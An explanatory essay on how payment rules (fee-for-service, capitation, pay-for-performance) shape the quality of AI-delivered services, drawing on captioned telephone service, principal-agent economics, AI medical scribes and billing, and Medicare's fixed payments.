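# Paying AI Service Providers for Quality Rather Than Volume

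## How a payment rule shapes the quality of a service

A payment rule is the formula that determines how much a provider earns for a service. It matters most when one party pays and another receives the service, as in public health insurance, because the payer must then rely on what it can count or measure. Health economists have argued for decades over whether to pay doctors and hospitals for each treatment, for each patient or for results. Governments and companies now face the same choice when they buy services that artificial intelligence (AI) delivers, from medical monitoring to customer support.

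Captioned telephone calls in the United States are a simple example. A caller who can speak but has difficulty hearing reads captions of the other party's words while listening. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, describes the service in *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026). Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces some captions alone, and a person called a communications assistant helps to produce others. The caller pays nothing for the captions. Hamilton CapTel, a captioning company, tells customers that a federally administered fund covers the cost of each minute of captions. Telephone companies pay into the fund. So the fund is the payer, the captioning company is the provider, and the caller with hearing loss is the user.

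The payer can count minutes of captioning, but their quality is much harder to observe. The FCC sets captioning companies' monthly payments by a per-minute formula, with separate formulas for ASR-only and human-assisted captions since *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the final report of a working group of user advocates, captioning companies and researchers, found that the industry still had no well-defined standard metrics twenty years after captioned phone service began. The FCC had proposed metrics for accuracy and delay in *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), but in mid-2024 nobody was measuring internet-based captions against a standard for either.

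Caption quality is hard to measure partly because a good caption has several properties. The words should be right, and they should arrive soon enough for the reader to answer in turn. On a call with several speakers, the reader also needs to know who is talking. Some errors are harmless, while others reverse the meaning of a sentence. The working group agreed unanimously that no single measure reflects caption quality for all users. It chose word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) only until someone identifies a better measure. Users can't reliably check the captions themselves, since someone who reads them because the voice is hard to hear often cannot tell that a word is missing. For now, accuracy, delay and the other properties are *unmeasured quality*, meaning aspects of a service that matter to users but are not measured under the payment rule.

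### Three forms of payment and one formula

Most payment rules are versions of three forms. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a paper by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, sets them out for medicine. *Fee-for-service* is a payment for each unit delivered, such as a visit, a scan or a minute of captions. *Capitation* is a fixed payment per person per period, however much service that person uses. *Pay-for-performance* ties some or all of the payment to measured quality or results. Contracts often combine these forms. In American medicine, for instance, pay-for-performance usually means fee-for-service payments that the payer adjusts based on quality or financial targets.

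One line of arithmetic covers all of these:

profit = fixed payment + (price × volume) + (bonus × measured score) − cost

Quality affects a provider's profit only through cost and revenue. Better service usually costs more to provide, and it raises revenue only to the extent that it brings in more volume, more users or a higher score.

Under pure fee-for-service, the fixed payment and the bonus are zero. The provider gains from every extra unit whose price exceeds its cost, whether or not the unit helps the user. Under pure capitation, the price and the bonus are zero, so the provider keeps every dollar it does not spend. It also gains by signing up more people, especially people who will use little. Pay-for-performance adds a bonus based on the score, so the provider gains from anything that raises the score. That may include improving the service, if that is the cheapest way to raise it.

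An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. A captioning company can run either of two systems. The good system costs 30 cents a minute, and a typical user needs 100 minutes a month, which comes to $30. The cheap system costs 10 cents a minute but makes more mistakes, so users keep asking people to repeat themselves and spend 120 minutes on the same conversations, which comes to $12.

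The payer sets its rates so that the good system brings in $50 per user under each payment rule. It pays 50 cents a minute under fee-for-service and $50 per user under capitation. Under pay-for-performance, it pays $14 per user plus a bonus of $40 multiplied by the share of test calls that the system captions acceptably. That share is 90% for the good system and 40% for the cheap one.

| Payment rule | Monthly profit per user, good system | Monthly profit per user, cheap system |
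|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $50 − $30 = $20 | $60 − $12 = $48 |
| Capitation | $50 − $30 = $20 | $50 − $12 = $38 |
| Pay-for-performance | $50 − $30 = $20 | $30 − $12 = $18 |

Fee-for-service does worst here, because the company earns $10 from minutes that its own mistakes create. Under capitation, those 20 minutes cost the company $2, but it is still $18 better off with the cheap system. Only pay-for-performance makes the more expensive system more profitable, and only by $2. A bonus works when its value multiplied by the gap in scores exceeds the gap in costs, which here is $20 against $18.

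The payment rule stops working once the company finds a cheaper way to raise its score. Suppose the company tunes the cheap system to the kind of calls in the test. The pass rate rises to 80% and the monthly cost to $14, while captions on ordinary calls stay as bad as before. Revenue is now $46 and profit is $32, well above the profit from the good system.

### When a stronger incentive makes the service worse

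Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out this problem in general form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an agent (the provider) divides effort among several tasks for a principal (the payer). The payer sees a signal of the effort on some tasks but not others, and pays a fixed sum plus a commission on the signals. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested in standardized exams.

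Take two tasks, of which the payer can measure only task 1, and suppose it measures that one without error. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the payer of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of effort the agent drops from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. The commission should therefore equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of measured work is worth $10 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth $8 a unit, the best commission is $6. If the unmeasured work is worth $20 a unit, the best commission is zero, and above $20 it is negative. Measurement error further reduces a positive commission when the agent dislikes risk. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative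 and the payer should raise the commission.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that sometimes the payer should offer no incentive at all. For example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. A job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner gets a worthless job. On a flat fee, the builder will do a moderate amount of work and divide it between punctuality and care as the homeowner asks.

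That proof depends on the assumption that people take some pleasure in work, up to a limit, and so will do a certain amount of it with no extra reward. This is plausible for builders and teachers, but less so for a company that sells a software service and must spend more on computing power or engineers to improve quality. Under a flat fee, such a company might provide only the minimum service the contract allows, and the case for weak incentives would then need other support, such as the company's concern for its reputation.

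Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that is suggestive but not decisive. Manufacturers rarely pay piece rates, and those that do often monitor quality carefully. Electronics firms that found individual sales hard to measure tended to employ their own sales staff, for whom the theory predicts lower commissions. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the lack of deadline bonuses in home building may have another explanation, since owners keep changing the design. They also suggest alternatives to weakening the bonus. A payer can restrict the activities that compete for the agent's attention, or give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people.

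### Mixing fixed and cost-based payment

In 1983, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, based on the diagnosis, instead of reimbursing their costs. Like capitation, this makes the provider bear the cost of each additional day. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modeled a doctor who chooses how much hospital care a patient receives and weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit.

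A doctor values a dollar of patient benefit as much as w dollars of hospital profit. When the payer covers all costs, the doctor's orders don't affect the hospital's profit, so the doctor orders care until more would not benefit the patient. Under a fixed payment, the doctor stops earlier, when w times the benefit of further care equals its cost. The patient gets the efficient amount of care if w is 1, but too little if w is between 0 and 1. Ellis and McGuire thought the second case more likely, because hospitals have power over the doctors who work with them.

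In an invented example, a day in hospital costs $400, and the benefit of further care starts at $1,000 a day and falls by $100 with each day of the stay. The efficient stay is six days, after which further care is worth less than it costs. Full reimbursement of costs leads to a ten-day stay, and a fixed payment with w at 0.5 leads to two days.

Ellis and McGuire proposed paying a smaller fixed sum plus a share r of actual costs. The share that produces the efficient amount of care is

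r = 1 − w

or half the costs in this example, which brings the stay back to six days. The mixture has other advantages. Because the fixed sum is smaller, the hospital gains less by admitting people who hardly need care, and because the payer shares the cost of expensive patients, the hospital gains less by turning them away. The practical weakness is that the payer has to know w. Ellis and McGuire suggested estimating it by comparing how strongly providers and patients each cut back on care when they bear its cost, but admitted that evidence on the provider side was scant.

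Newhouse, another health economist, describes a trade-off between efficiency and selection. A provider that bears more of the cost of each service it provides has more reason to economize, but also more reason to avoid expensive patients.

Ellis (1998) modeled that second reaction in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, with two providers who compete for patients. In his model, creaming means giving low-cost patients too much service, skimping means giving high-cost patients too little, and dumping means avoiding high-cost patients. When the payer reimburses costs, both providers give every patient too much service. Under fixed payment, they cream low-cost patients and skimp on high-cost ones, and a provider that dumps some high-cost patients also skimps on others. The same provider can therefore give some users excellent service and others poor service, which an average quality score would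 hide.

### Five harms

The later cases involve five kinds of harm, and each corresponds to some part of the profit formula.

*Inflated volume* is service that the provider delivers because the payer pays for it, not because the user needs it. It results from the price-times-volume term, so fee-for-service encourages it most directly.

A provider is *skimping* when it withholds service or quality that would be worth its cost, because it keeps the money it saves. Ellis applied the word to high-cost patients, but providers can skimp on any user. People usually associate skimping with capitation, but the captioning example shows that fee-for-service also encourages it when the payer cannot tell a good minute of captioning from a bad one.

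*Cream-skimming* means seeking users who are cheap to serve or likely to do well, and avoiding the others. It includes both dumping and providing extra service to attract low-cost users. A fixed payment can cause it, and so can a bonus, because a provider can raise its average score by choosing its users.

*Burden shifting* means cutting the provider's costs by making users spend time, effort or money. In the example, users of the cheap captions spent 20 extra minutes a month on the phone asking people to repeat themselves. It also happens when users have to appeal a wrong decision or try a support line several times to get one answer. Payers can easily overlook this harm because users' time does not appear in anyone's accounts.

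*Metric gaming* is raising a measure tied to payment without improving what the measure stands for. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave students answers to the statewide tests to improve the teacher's own performance rating. A related practice is *upcoding*, in which a provider records a service or a patient as more complex than it is to get a higher payment.

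### What normally restrains providers

Providers do not take every opportunity that the formula offers. In Ellis and McGuire's model, the weight w, which represents a doctor's regard for the patient, restrains them, and professional norms help to sustain it. Ellis and McGuire also expected the threat of malpractice suits, established practice habits and patients' expectations to limit any cuts in hospital care, at least in the short run. They were less hopeful about later years, when hospitals would compete for doctors who cared more about hospital profits.

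Liability works best against gross failures. Ellis and McGuire thought that a careful hospital could still cut services below an acceptable level without losing in court. The same would hold for captions. A lawsuit needs an injury that someone can trace to a particular error, and a service that is slightly worse on every call seldom causes such an injury.

Competition depends on users who notice bad service and leave. In the captioning example, the cheap system earns $38 per user under capitation and the good one $20, so the cheap system would have to drive away more than 47% of the company's users before the good one earned more that month. Under fee-for-service the figure is 58%. That many users are unlikely to leave unless they can judge quality and have a better service to switch to.

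Ellis and McGuire also object to relying on competition because a hospital that receives a fixed payment may not want a reputation for quality. The patients with the most reason to search for a good hospital are often those who cost the most to treat. In any case, patients did little shopping around and generally accepted their doctors' recommendations.

### What changes when AI delivers the service

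A doctor or an interpreter can work only so many hours in a day, which used to limit how far a provider could inflate volume. AI largely removes that limit. PHTI expects the cost of an additional unit of AI-delivered care, at scale, to approach the cost of the computation, which is close to zero. A price that once covered an hour of skilled work is then almost all profit, and the provider can supply as many units as the payer will accept. The same low cost should have a milder effect under capitation, where the provider saves little by refusing a user one more minute or message and so has less reason to skimp on the amount of service.

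A provider paid a fixed price per unit is tempted to lower the quality of each unit, because the best models can cost much more to run than adequate ones. A hospital that wants to economize has to get many doctors to cooperate, whereas a software company can change the model behind a service for every user at once, for better or worse. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) analyzes this problem for language models sold at a fixed price per token (a word or piece of a word). The seller picks the model that produces each answer and can quietly use a cheaper one, perhaps for only 5% of requests. Because the output of such models varies at random anyway, the buyer cannot easily tell a substitution from bad luck. The paper proposes contracts that pay according to measured quality. In captioning, the FCC requires certified companies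 to report substantive changes to their services, but this safeguard works only if the company reports honestly and regards the change as substantive.

Professional norms also have less influence on ASR-only calls. In Ellis and McGuire's model, the weight w belongs to a doctor who treats the patient and can object to a cut. An ASR-only call has nobody in that position, and the managers who choose the system may never meet a user.

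AI services can, however, keep a more complete record than most services that people deliver. A system can log every input and output, with the time and the model version. An auditor with access to the logs could rerun a sample through a stronger system, compare error rates between groups of users, or find the date on which quality fell. But keeping or reading the logs may not be allowed. *TRS Businesses* (2020), from the National Association of the Deaf, quotes the federal rule that forbids communications assistants to keep records of a conversation's content after the call ends. If the same limit applies to captions that software produces, auditors lose their most useful evidence at the end of each call, and the payer has to rely on test calls, which a provider can learn to recognize.

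## Fee-for-service medicine and paying for each use of clinical AI

Economists have long argued that fee-for-service encourages doctors to provide more care, but a simple comparison of fees and volumes cannot prove it, because payers may set higher fees where care is scarce or expensive to provide. In 1997 Medicare changed many doctors' fees for an administrative reason, which allowed a better test.

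### How doctors responded to a change in fees

Medicare calculates a doctor's fee by multiplying three numbers, as Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) explain in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* The first is a national conversion factor in dollars. The second is the service's *relative value units* (RVUs), which measure the resources needed to provide it. The third is a geographic factor that adjusts for local rents, wages and malpractice premiums. At the 2005 conversion factor of about $37.90, a service worth 2 RVUs paid $72.00 where the geographic factor was 0.95 and $73.50 where it was 0.97.

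In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 payment areas into 89. Several states each became a single area, so fees generally rose in rural areas and fell in cities, for reasons largely unrelated to local changes in patients or costs. Clemens and Gottlieb compared how the amount of care changed in places with different fee changes, and allowed for the possibility that rural and urban areas already had different trends.

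On average, a 2% increase in fees led to a 3% increase in care. The response took several years to develop and came mainly from more intensive services, while the total number of services changed little. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more than cancer procedures or dialysis, where doctors have less discretion. There was also modest evidence that higher fees led doctors other than radiologists to acquire MRI scanners and scan more patients.

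These estimates matter for public budgets. US federal forecasters assumed that doctors would offset 30% to 50% of a fee change by moving volume in the opposite direction. Under that assumption, a 2% fee cut reduces spending by 1% to 1.4%. Under Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate, volume also falls by 3%, so spending falls by almost 5%.

Among patients with cardiovascular disease, higher fees led to more services without significantly affecting deaths, hospital admissions or heart attacks, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit that patients would care about.

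Coey (2015), in *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, found a similar pattern for heart attacks. Private insurance plans pay doctors different amounts for the same treatments. Invasive treatments made up a larger share of care in plans that paid more for them, even after Coey controlled for patients' diagnoses and many provider characteristics. Patients in different plans could still differ in ways that insurance claims do not record, but Coey's further checks made this an unlikely explanation.

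Paying for volume may also help patients get valuable treatment. Clemens and Gottlieb acknowledge this and trace the point to Ellis and McGuire, in whose model a doctor under fixed payment stops treatment too early. *Physicians care about patients and money*, from The Incidental Economist, describes how Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen tested the idea with medical students, who chose how much care to give under different payment rules. Both money and the patients' health influenced the students' choices. They gave too much care under fee-for-service and too little under capitation, and patients who needed a lot of care did better under fee-for-service.

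Patients with high blood pressure may need more care. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control, according to PHTI. If paying a fee for each AI check-in brought treatment to the others, the higher volume could be a benefit.

### Codes and add-on payments for AI

American doctors bill for most services with standard codes, and a few of these now cover work that software does. A code introduced in 2021 covers diabetic eye screening in which software examines photographs of the retina and reports a result without a doctor reviewing the images. Medicare's first national rate for the exam, in 2022, was roughly $45.

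Medicare can also pay hospitals part of the cost of a new technology for two or three years, on top of its fixed payment for a stay. In late 2020 it began paying up to $1,040 per use for ContaCT, Viz.ai's software that checks brain scans for signs of a major stroke and alerts a specialist.

Per-use payments cover only a small part of the clinical AI market. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022) reported that regulators had approved hundreds of AI devices by 2022, but payers reimbursed only selected image-based ones for each use. In 2026, PHTI still found few ways to pay for AI-delivered services.

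Parikh and Helmchen argue that paying per use may lead to overuse, as it has with traditional medical devices. The risk is greatest when the provider buys the software for a flat fee. Suppose a hospital pays $52,000 a year for unlimited use of a scanning tool and receives $1,040 each time it uses the tool on an eligible patient. The first 50 uses cover the subscription. Each use after that brings in $1,040 and costs almost nothing, so the hospital has a reason to run the tool on patients who are unlikely to benefit.

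Diabetic eye screening is less exposed to this problem because a patient needs an exam only every year or so, and a payer can reject a second claim. Software that could run on every scan or monitor a patient continuously has no such limit.

Parikh and Helmchen describe five other approaches, which payers could combine with each other or with existing payments:

- reward better outcomes instead of volume;
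- make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a future product if it meets agreed terms;
- pay for a new AI application only for a limited time;
- reward interoperability, the ability to exchange data with other systems;
- reward developers or providers for reducing bias, for example when a tool is less accurate for some groups of patients.

Only some of these approaches would do much to reduce overuse. Paying for outcomes removes the gain from a useless scan, and a time limit sets a date when the payer can stop or lower the payment. Bonuses for interoperability and reduced bias reward aspects of quality that a per-use fee does not reward, but the provider would still profit from every extra use. An advance market commitment mainly encourages developers to create a product, and its effect on volume depends on what the payer promises to buy.

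### Fees designed for clinicians' time

PHTI's July 2026 report extends the argument from individual devices to medical fees in general. Fee-for-service rates are set on the assumption that more care takes more of a clinician's time, which is not true of care that AI delivers.

PHTI uses blood pressure treatment to show how the problem grows as software takes over more of the work. Without AI, a patient brings readings taken at home to a visit, and the clinician adjusts the medication. An assistive tool monitors the readings and drafts a medication change, which a clinician must approve. Payers could adapt existing supervision codes for this work, and the clinician's working hours would still limit volume. But if each review takes less time and the fee stays the same, the clinician can bill for more patients and total spending rises. An autonomous system adjusts the medication with little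 human involvement, so hardly anything limits the number of billable adjustments.

PHTI therefore recommends against creating new codes for autonomous AI unless they are priced low and tied to results. It suggests setting rates high enough at first to encourage adoption, then lowering them as use grows and costs fall. Payers could also withhold part of the payment until results appear, as Medicare's new ACCESS model does.

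Setting the right price would be difficult. If the rate is too low, providers may avoid the AI service, offer it only to patient groups for whom it is profitable, or shift toward work that pays better. Capitation removes the reward for extra volume, but PHTI doubts that it does enough to encourage adoption. Providers have to retrain staff and redesign their work, often for only the share of patients whose insurers pay this way. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organizations with contracts that reward lower total spending. Only a third of the organizations had adopted digital technology for one widespread chronic condition.

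These conclusions come from a May 2026 workshop of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors, academics and federal agencies. The participants did not test a payment rule. Their forecast of higher spending follows from the economics of fee-for-service and is consistent with Clemens and Gottlieb's results, but the size of the effect for clinical AI is unknown.

### When a faster visit costs the doctor money

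Fee-for-service can also discourage useful AI. HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) reports an argument that Vakili and colleagues made in *NEJM Catalyst*. If a doctor bills by time and an AI tool cuts a visit from 30 minutes to 15, the doctor's pay for the visit falls sharply. A tool that handles simple cases by itself is worse for the doctor because "it takes away your easy visits," as Vakili told HFMA.

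This and PHTI's warning about inflated volume can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The result depends on how the doctor bills and whether other patients are waiting. In an invented example, a doctor sees 12 patients a day for half an hour each and earns $120 per visit, or $1,440 a day. An AI tool then halves the length of each visit.

| How the doctor bills | Daily income if the freed time stays empty | Daily income if 12 more patients fill it |
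|---|---:|---:|
| By time, $60 for 15 minutes | $720 | $1,440 |
| By complexity, $120 per visit | $1,440 | $2,880 |

If the tool halves the length of a visit, a doctor who bills by time earns the same as before when there are enough extra patients to fill the day, and half as much when there are none. Either way, the payer gets each visit at half the price. A doctor who bills by complexity can double the day's income by seeing twice as many patients, which also doubles the payer's spending. American doctors can often choose between these billing methods for office visits, so the same tool may raise spending in one clinic and go unused in another.

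Vakili and colleagues propose paying doctors for managing medical AI devices according to the complexity of the care, so that a shorter visit doesn't reduce their income. That would remove the penalty for adopting AI. But in the example, it would move doctors from the first row of the table to the second, where the payer has to worry about volume. HFMA says the proposal ties the use of AI tools to better outcomes, but this would help only if the payer can measure outcomes well enough to refuse payment for visits of little value.

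### AI note-taking and what doctors bill

The largest body of evidence on AI and medical billing concerns AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes. The payer usually pays nothing extra for a scribe, but the notes help determine what it pays for the visit. Doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, up to level 5. Since 2021, the level has depended on the complexity of the medical decisions or the doctor's total time. A more detailed note can support a higher level.

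The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

Three recent studies compare changes in billing among clinicians who gained access to a scribe with changes among those who did not have one at the time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers five academic medical centers. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers one of the five, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in more detail, so the two results are not independent. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) covers a hospital network that introduced the scribe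 Abridge in stages.

| Study | Clinicians | Extra visits | Change in billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 with a scribe, 6,772 without | 0.49 a week (1.7%) | $167 more a month |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 with a scribe, 867 without | 0.80 a week | 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth about $254 a month |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868, with different start dates | 5 to 6 a month | About 20% more work RVUs a month, including about 3 more visits at levels 4 and 5 |

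In the five-center study, the extra visits may explain the whole increase in revenue. There were about two extra visits a month, so the $167 increase works out to roughly $79 per visit, about what an ordinary office visit might bring in. The average therefore gives little sign that doctors billed more per visit, although the estimates for visits and revenue are both uncertain.

The UCSF data do show such an increase. UCSF reports gains of 5.8% in RVUs and 2.8% in visits, so roughly half the extra billing came from more visits and half from more RVUs per visit. The increase per visit was small. Holmgren and colleagues estimate it at 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.30 at Medicare's 2025 rates, after adjusting for the length of the visit and the patient's other illnesses. If moving up a billing level adds $40, that equals moving one visit in 30 up a level.

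In both studies, most of the clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, which is a weakness because doctors who planned to see more patients may have signed up first. Self-selection may also affect a study of primary care in one academic system that I.M. Matters (2025) describes, in which financial productivity was 12.1% higher by the fiftieth day.

Aslim and colleagues have a stronger design in this respect, since the network staggered access and did not tell doctors exactly when they would get it. Yet they found a much larger effect. This may be because many doctors in the sample saw relatively few outpatients, so five or six more visits made a large percentage difference. The doctors averaged 29 AI-drafted notes a month. Aslim and colleagues also thank Abridge, the company whose product the result favors, for administrative support.

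### Fuller records or upcoding?

Higher billing per visit can have an innocent explanation. Doctors who are short of time often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit, according to Bobby DuPre, a medical information executive quoted by Advisory Board (2026). A scribe's fuller notes may show that the same visit qualified for level 4 or 5. Scribes also suggest codes that doctors might not have added. If those codes are right, the doctor was underpaid before, but if they are wrong, the scribe is helping the doctor upcode.

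Vendors have commercial reasons to encourage higher billing. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that the scribe company Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance." They also cite a Texas cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes. They caution that such increases often reflect details that doctors used to leave out.

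Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose between 2018 and 2024 at six health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. The increase was 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. But the study has no comparison group, includes years before most of the systems' doctors could have used a modern scribe, and spans the 2021 change in billing rules. In Trilliant's own national figures, the share of established patients' office visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems may have happened without the scribes.

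Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. Upcoding could happen without one. If a widely used product tends to suggest the higher of two plausible codes, and busy doctors accept the suggestion, billing will rise at many hospitals.

Insurers have tried to answer the question by checking whether treatment rose along with the codes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* examined hospital claims from insurers with about 62 million members. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the association attributed about a fifth of the increase, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without more care. In September 2026, the association put the cost of this coding at about $942 million over two years, according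 to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

The association's most specific example is anemia caused by blood loss in maternity patients. At the 10% of hospitals where recorded case complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from about 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025, Becker's reports in *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*. Digital Health Insights notes that transfusions did not rise significantly and that the link to AI is not definitive.

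This is good evidence that insurers paid more without buying more treatment, but it does not establish upcoding. If hospitals had previously failed to record mild anemia, better records would also increase diagnoses without increasing transfusions. The sample also exaggerates the trend, because the association selected the hospitals with the fastest growth in recorded complexity. The claims concern hospital billing tools more broadly, so they provide little evidence about scribes in doctors' offices.

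Evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Insurers did not reject more claims from UCSF doctors with scribes, but a detailed note can satisfy an insurer even if it describes the visit inaccurately. Holmgren and colleagues say they cannot distinguish accurate coding from upcoding with their data. Aslim and colleagues claim that the higher-level visits reflect real care because the scribe captures each visit more completely. That does not follow, since a more complete record could raise a visit's billing level even if the doctor did the same work as before.

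A randomized trial gives some support to the innocent explanation. *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, from Consultant360, summarizes the trial, in which groups of clinicians received a scribe at different, randomly assigned times. Billing diagnosis codes became more accurate. This makes it less likely that scribes generally fill records with false diagnoses, but a correct diagnosis does not determine whether a visit should be billed at level 3 or level 4.

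The most direct test would be to compare recordings of visits with the final notes and codes. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of recordings against signed notes, and Trilliant agrees that the evidence for an audit exists. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so an auditor there would have to collect a sample within that time. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health plans to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of more visits from that of more intensive coding. Claims from a national sample should give a better estimate of the cost, but they cannot show what happened during the visits.

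### How insurers are responding

Some insurers have begun to lower payments without waiting for this evidence. In October 2025 Cigna began reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the records clearly support the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls insurers' accusations of upcoding unsubstantiated and objects that automated programs cut payments without anyone reviewing the medical records. Such cuts can shift work to doctors who billed correctly but now have to appeal.

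Even accurate records can raise costs for payers, because doctors and insurers agreed on many existing fees when notes were less complete. If nearly every doctor starts billing at a higher level for the same work, an insurer can lower the fee for each level. Dai and colleagues expect employers and workers to pay higher premiums until that happens. Afterward, practices without a scribe lose money, because they receive the lower fees without having billed at the higher levels. Small practices and clinics for poorer patients are the most likely to lack a scribe, since they have less money to buy the software and fewer staff to set it up.

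## Fixed payments in Medicare: hospital stays and private plans

Medicare introduced fixed payments for hospital stays in 1983 and for private insurance plans in 1985. The amount of care fell in both cases, but it is harder to establish how much of the lost care was necessary.

### A set price for each hospital stay

RAND, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, studied what happened to patients once Medicare paid hospitals a set price instead of reimbursing their costs. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarizes the results.

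The whole country changed over at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. They collected data on 16,758 patients from 300 hospitals in five states, half treated in 1981–82 and half in 1985–86. All the patients had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke.

*Comparing Outcomes of Care* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) reports outcomes for 14,012 patients. Hospital stays became 24% shorter. The share of patients who died in the hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but that overstates the improvement, because patients who leave earlier are more likely to die somewhere else. The death rate within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The share who died within 180 days hardly changed, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

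Treatment improved for heart attack, stroke and heart failure, and did not change significantly for the other two conditions. Treatment had already been improving before 1983, so the new payment probably didn't cause the improvement. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show whether treatment would have improved faster under the old system. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, tried to isolate the payment's effect by examining trends over time and comparing groups of patients and hospitals. They concluded that the new payment had not affected mortality.

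However, the share of patients who left the hospital in unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, which implies an increase from about 14% to 17%. Of these patients, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of those who left in stable condition.

A rough calculation shows why overall mortality could fall anyway. Among 1,000 patients, about 30 more left the hospital in unstable condition than before. If leaving too early raised their risk of death by the full 6 percentage points, that meant about two more deaths, too few to outweigh a modest general improvement. The real number may be lower, since some of these patients would have been at higher risk wherever they recovered.

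Families took over some of the hospitals' work, an example of burden shifting. The number of patients who went home in unstable condition rose by 43%. Among patients who had been living at home, the share discharged somewhere else rose by 4 percentage points. *Characterizing pre-discharge interventions to reduce length of stay for older adults*, a review of later research, reports that referrals to nursing homes and other follow-up care rose from 38% to 60%. Medicare paid for some of the follow-up care, which offset part of its saving from shorter stays.

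*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments*, an economic study of the same reform, found that when a hospital's average price fell, more of its patients died in the hospital or soon after discharge. The difference disappeared within one or two years, so lower prices seem to have brought some deaths forward without adding to the long-run total. It also found that readmissions rose because hospitals no longer earned anything for additional treatment. RAND found no change in readmissions for its five conditions, so patients with other conditions may account for the increase.

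RAND's researchers recommended that hospitals assess more systematically whether patients are ready to leave, and that Medicare regularly collect clinical data for as long as it pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay.

### How Medicare pays private plans

In *Medicare Advantage*, a private plan takes responsibility for nearly all of a member's medical care in return for a fixed payment. In 2025, 55% of eligible people belonged to such a plan. The others were in traditional Medicare, which pays most doctors fee-for-service. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, explains the payment in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). Medicare calculates it in four steps:

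1. Medicare sets a *benchmark* for each county, between 95% and 115% of what it expects to spend on an average person in traditional Medicare there. A plan with a high quality rating usually gets a benchmark 5 percentage points higher.
2. The plan submits a *bid*, its estimate of what it needs to cover a person of average health, including administration and profit.
3. If the bid is below the benchmark, as nearly all bids were for 2026, the plan also receives a *rebate*, typically 65% or 70% of the difference. It must use the rebate for extra benefits, such as lower premiums or vision care, although it can keep part for administration and profit.
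4. Medicare multiplies the payment by the member's *risk score*, which is 1.0 for a person with average expected costs and higher for someone who is likely to cost more.

The fourth step is risk adjustment. Without it, a plan would lose money on most people with serious illnesses and have a strong reason to avoid them. Each person's risk score depends on age, sex, disability and similar facts, and on the diagnoses the plan reported for the previous year.

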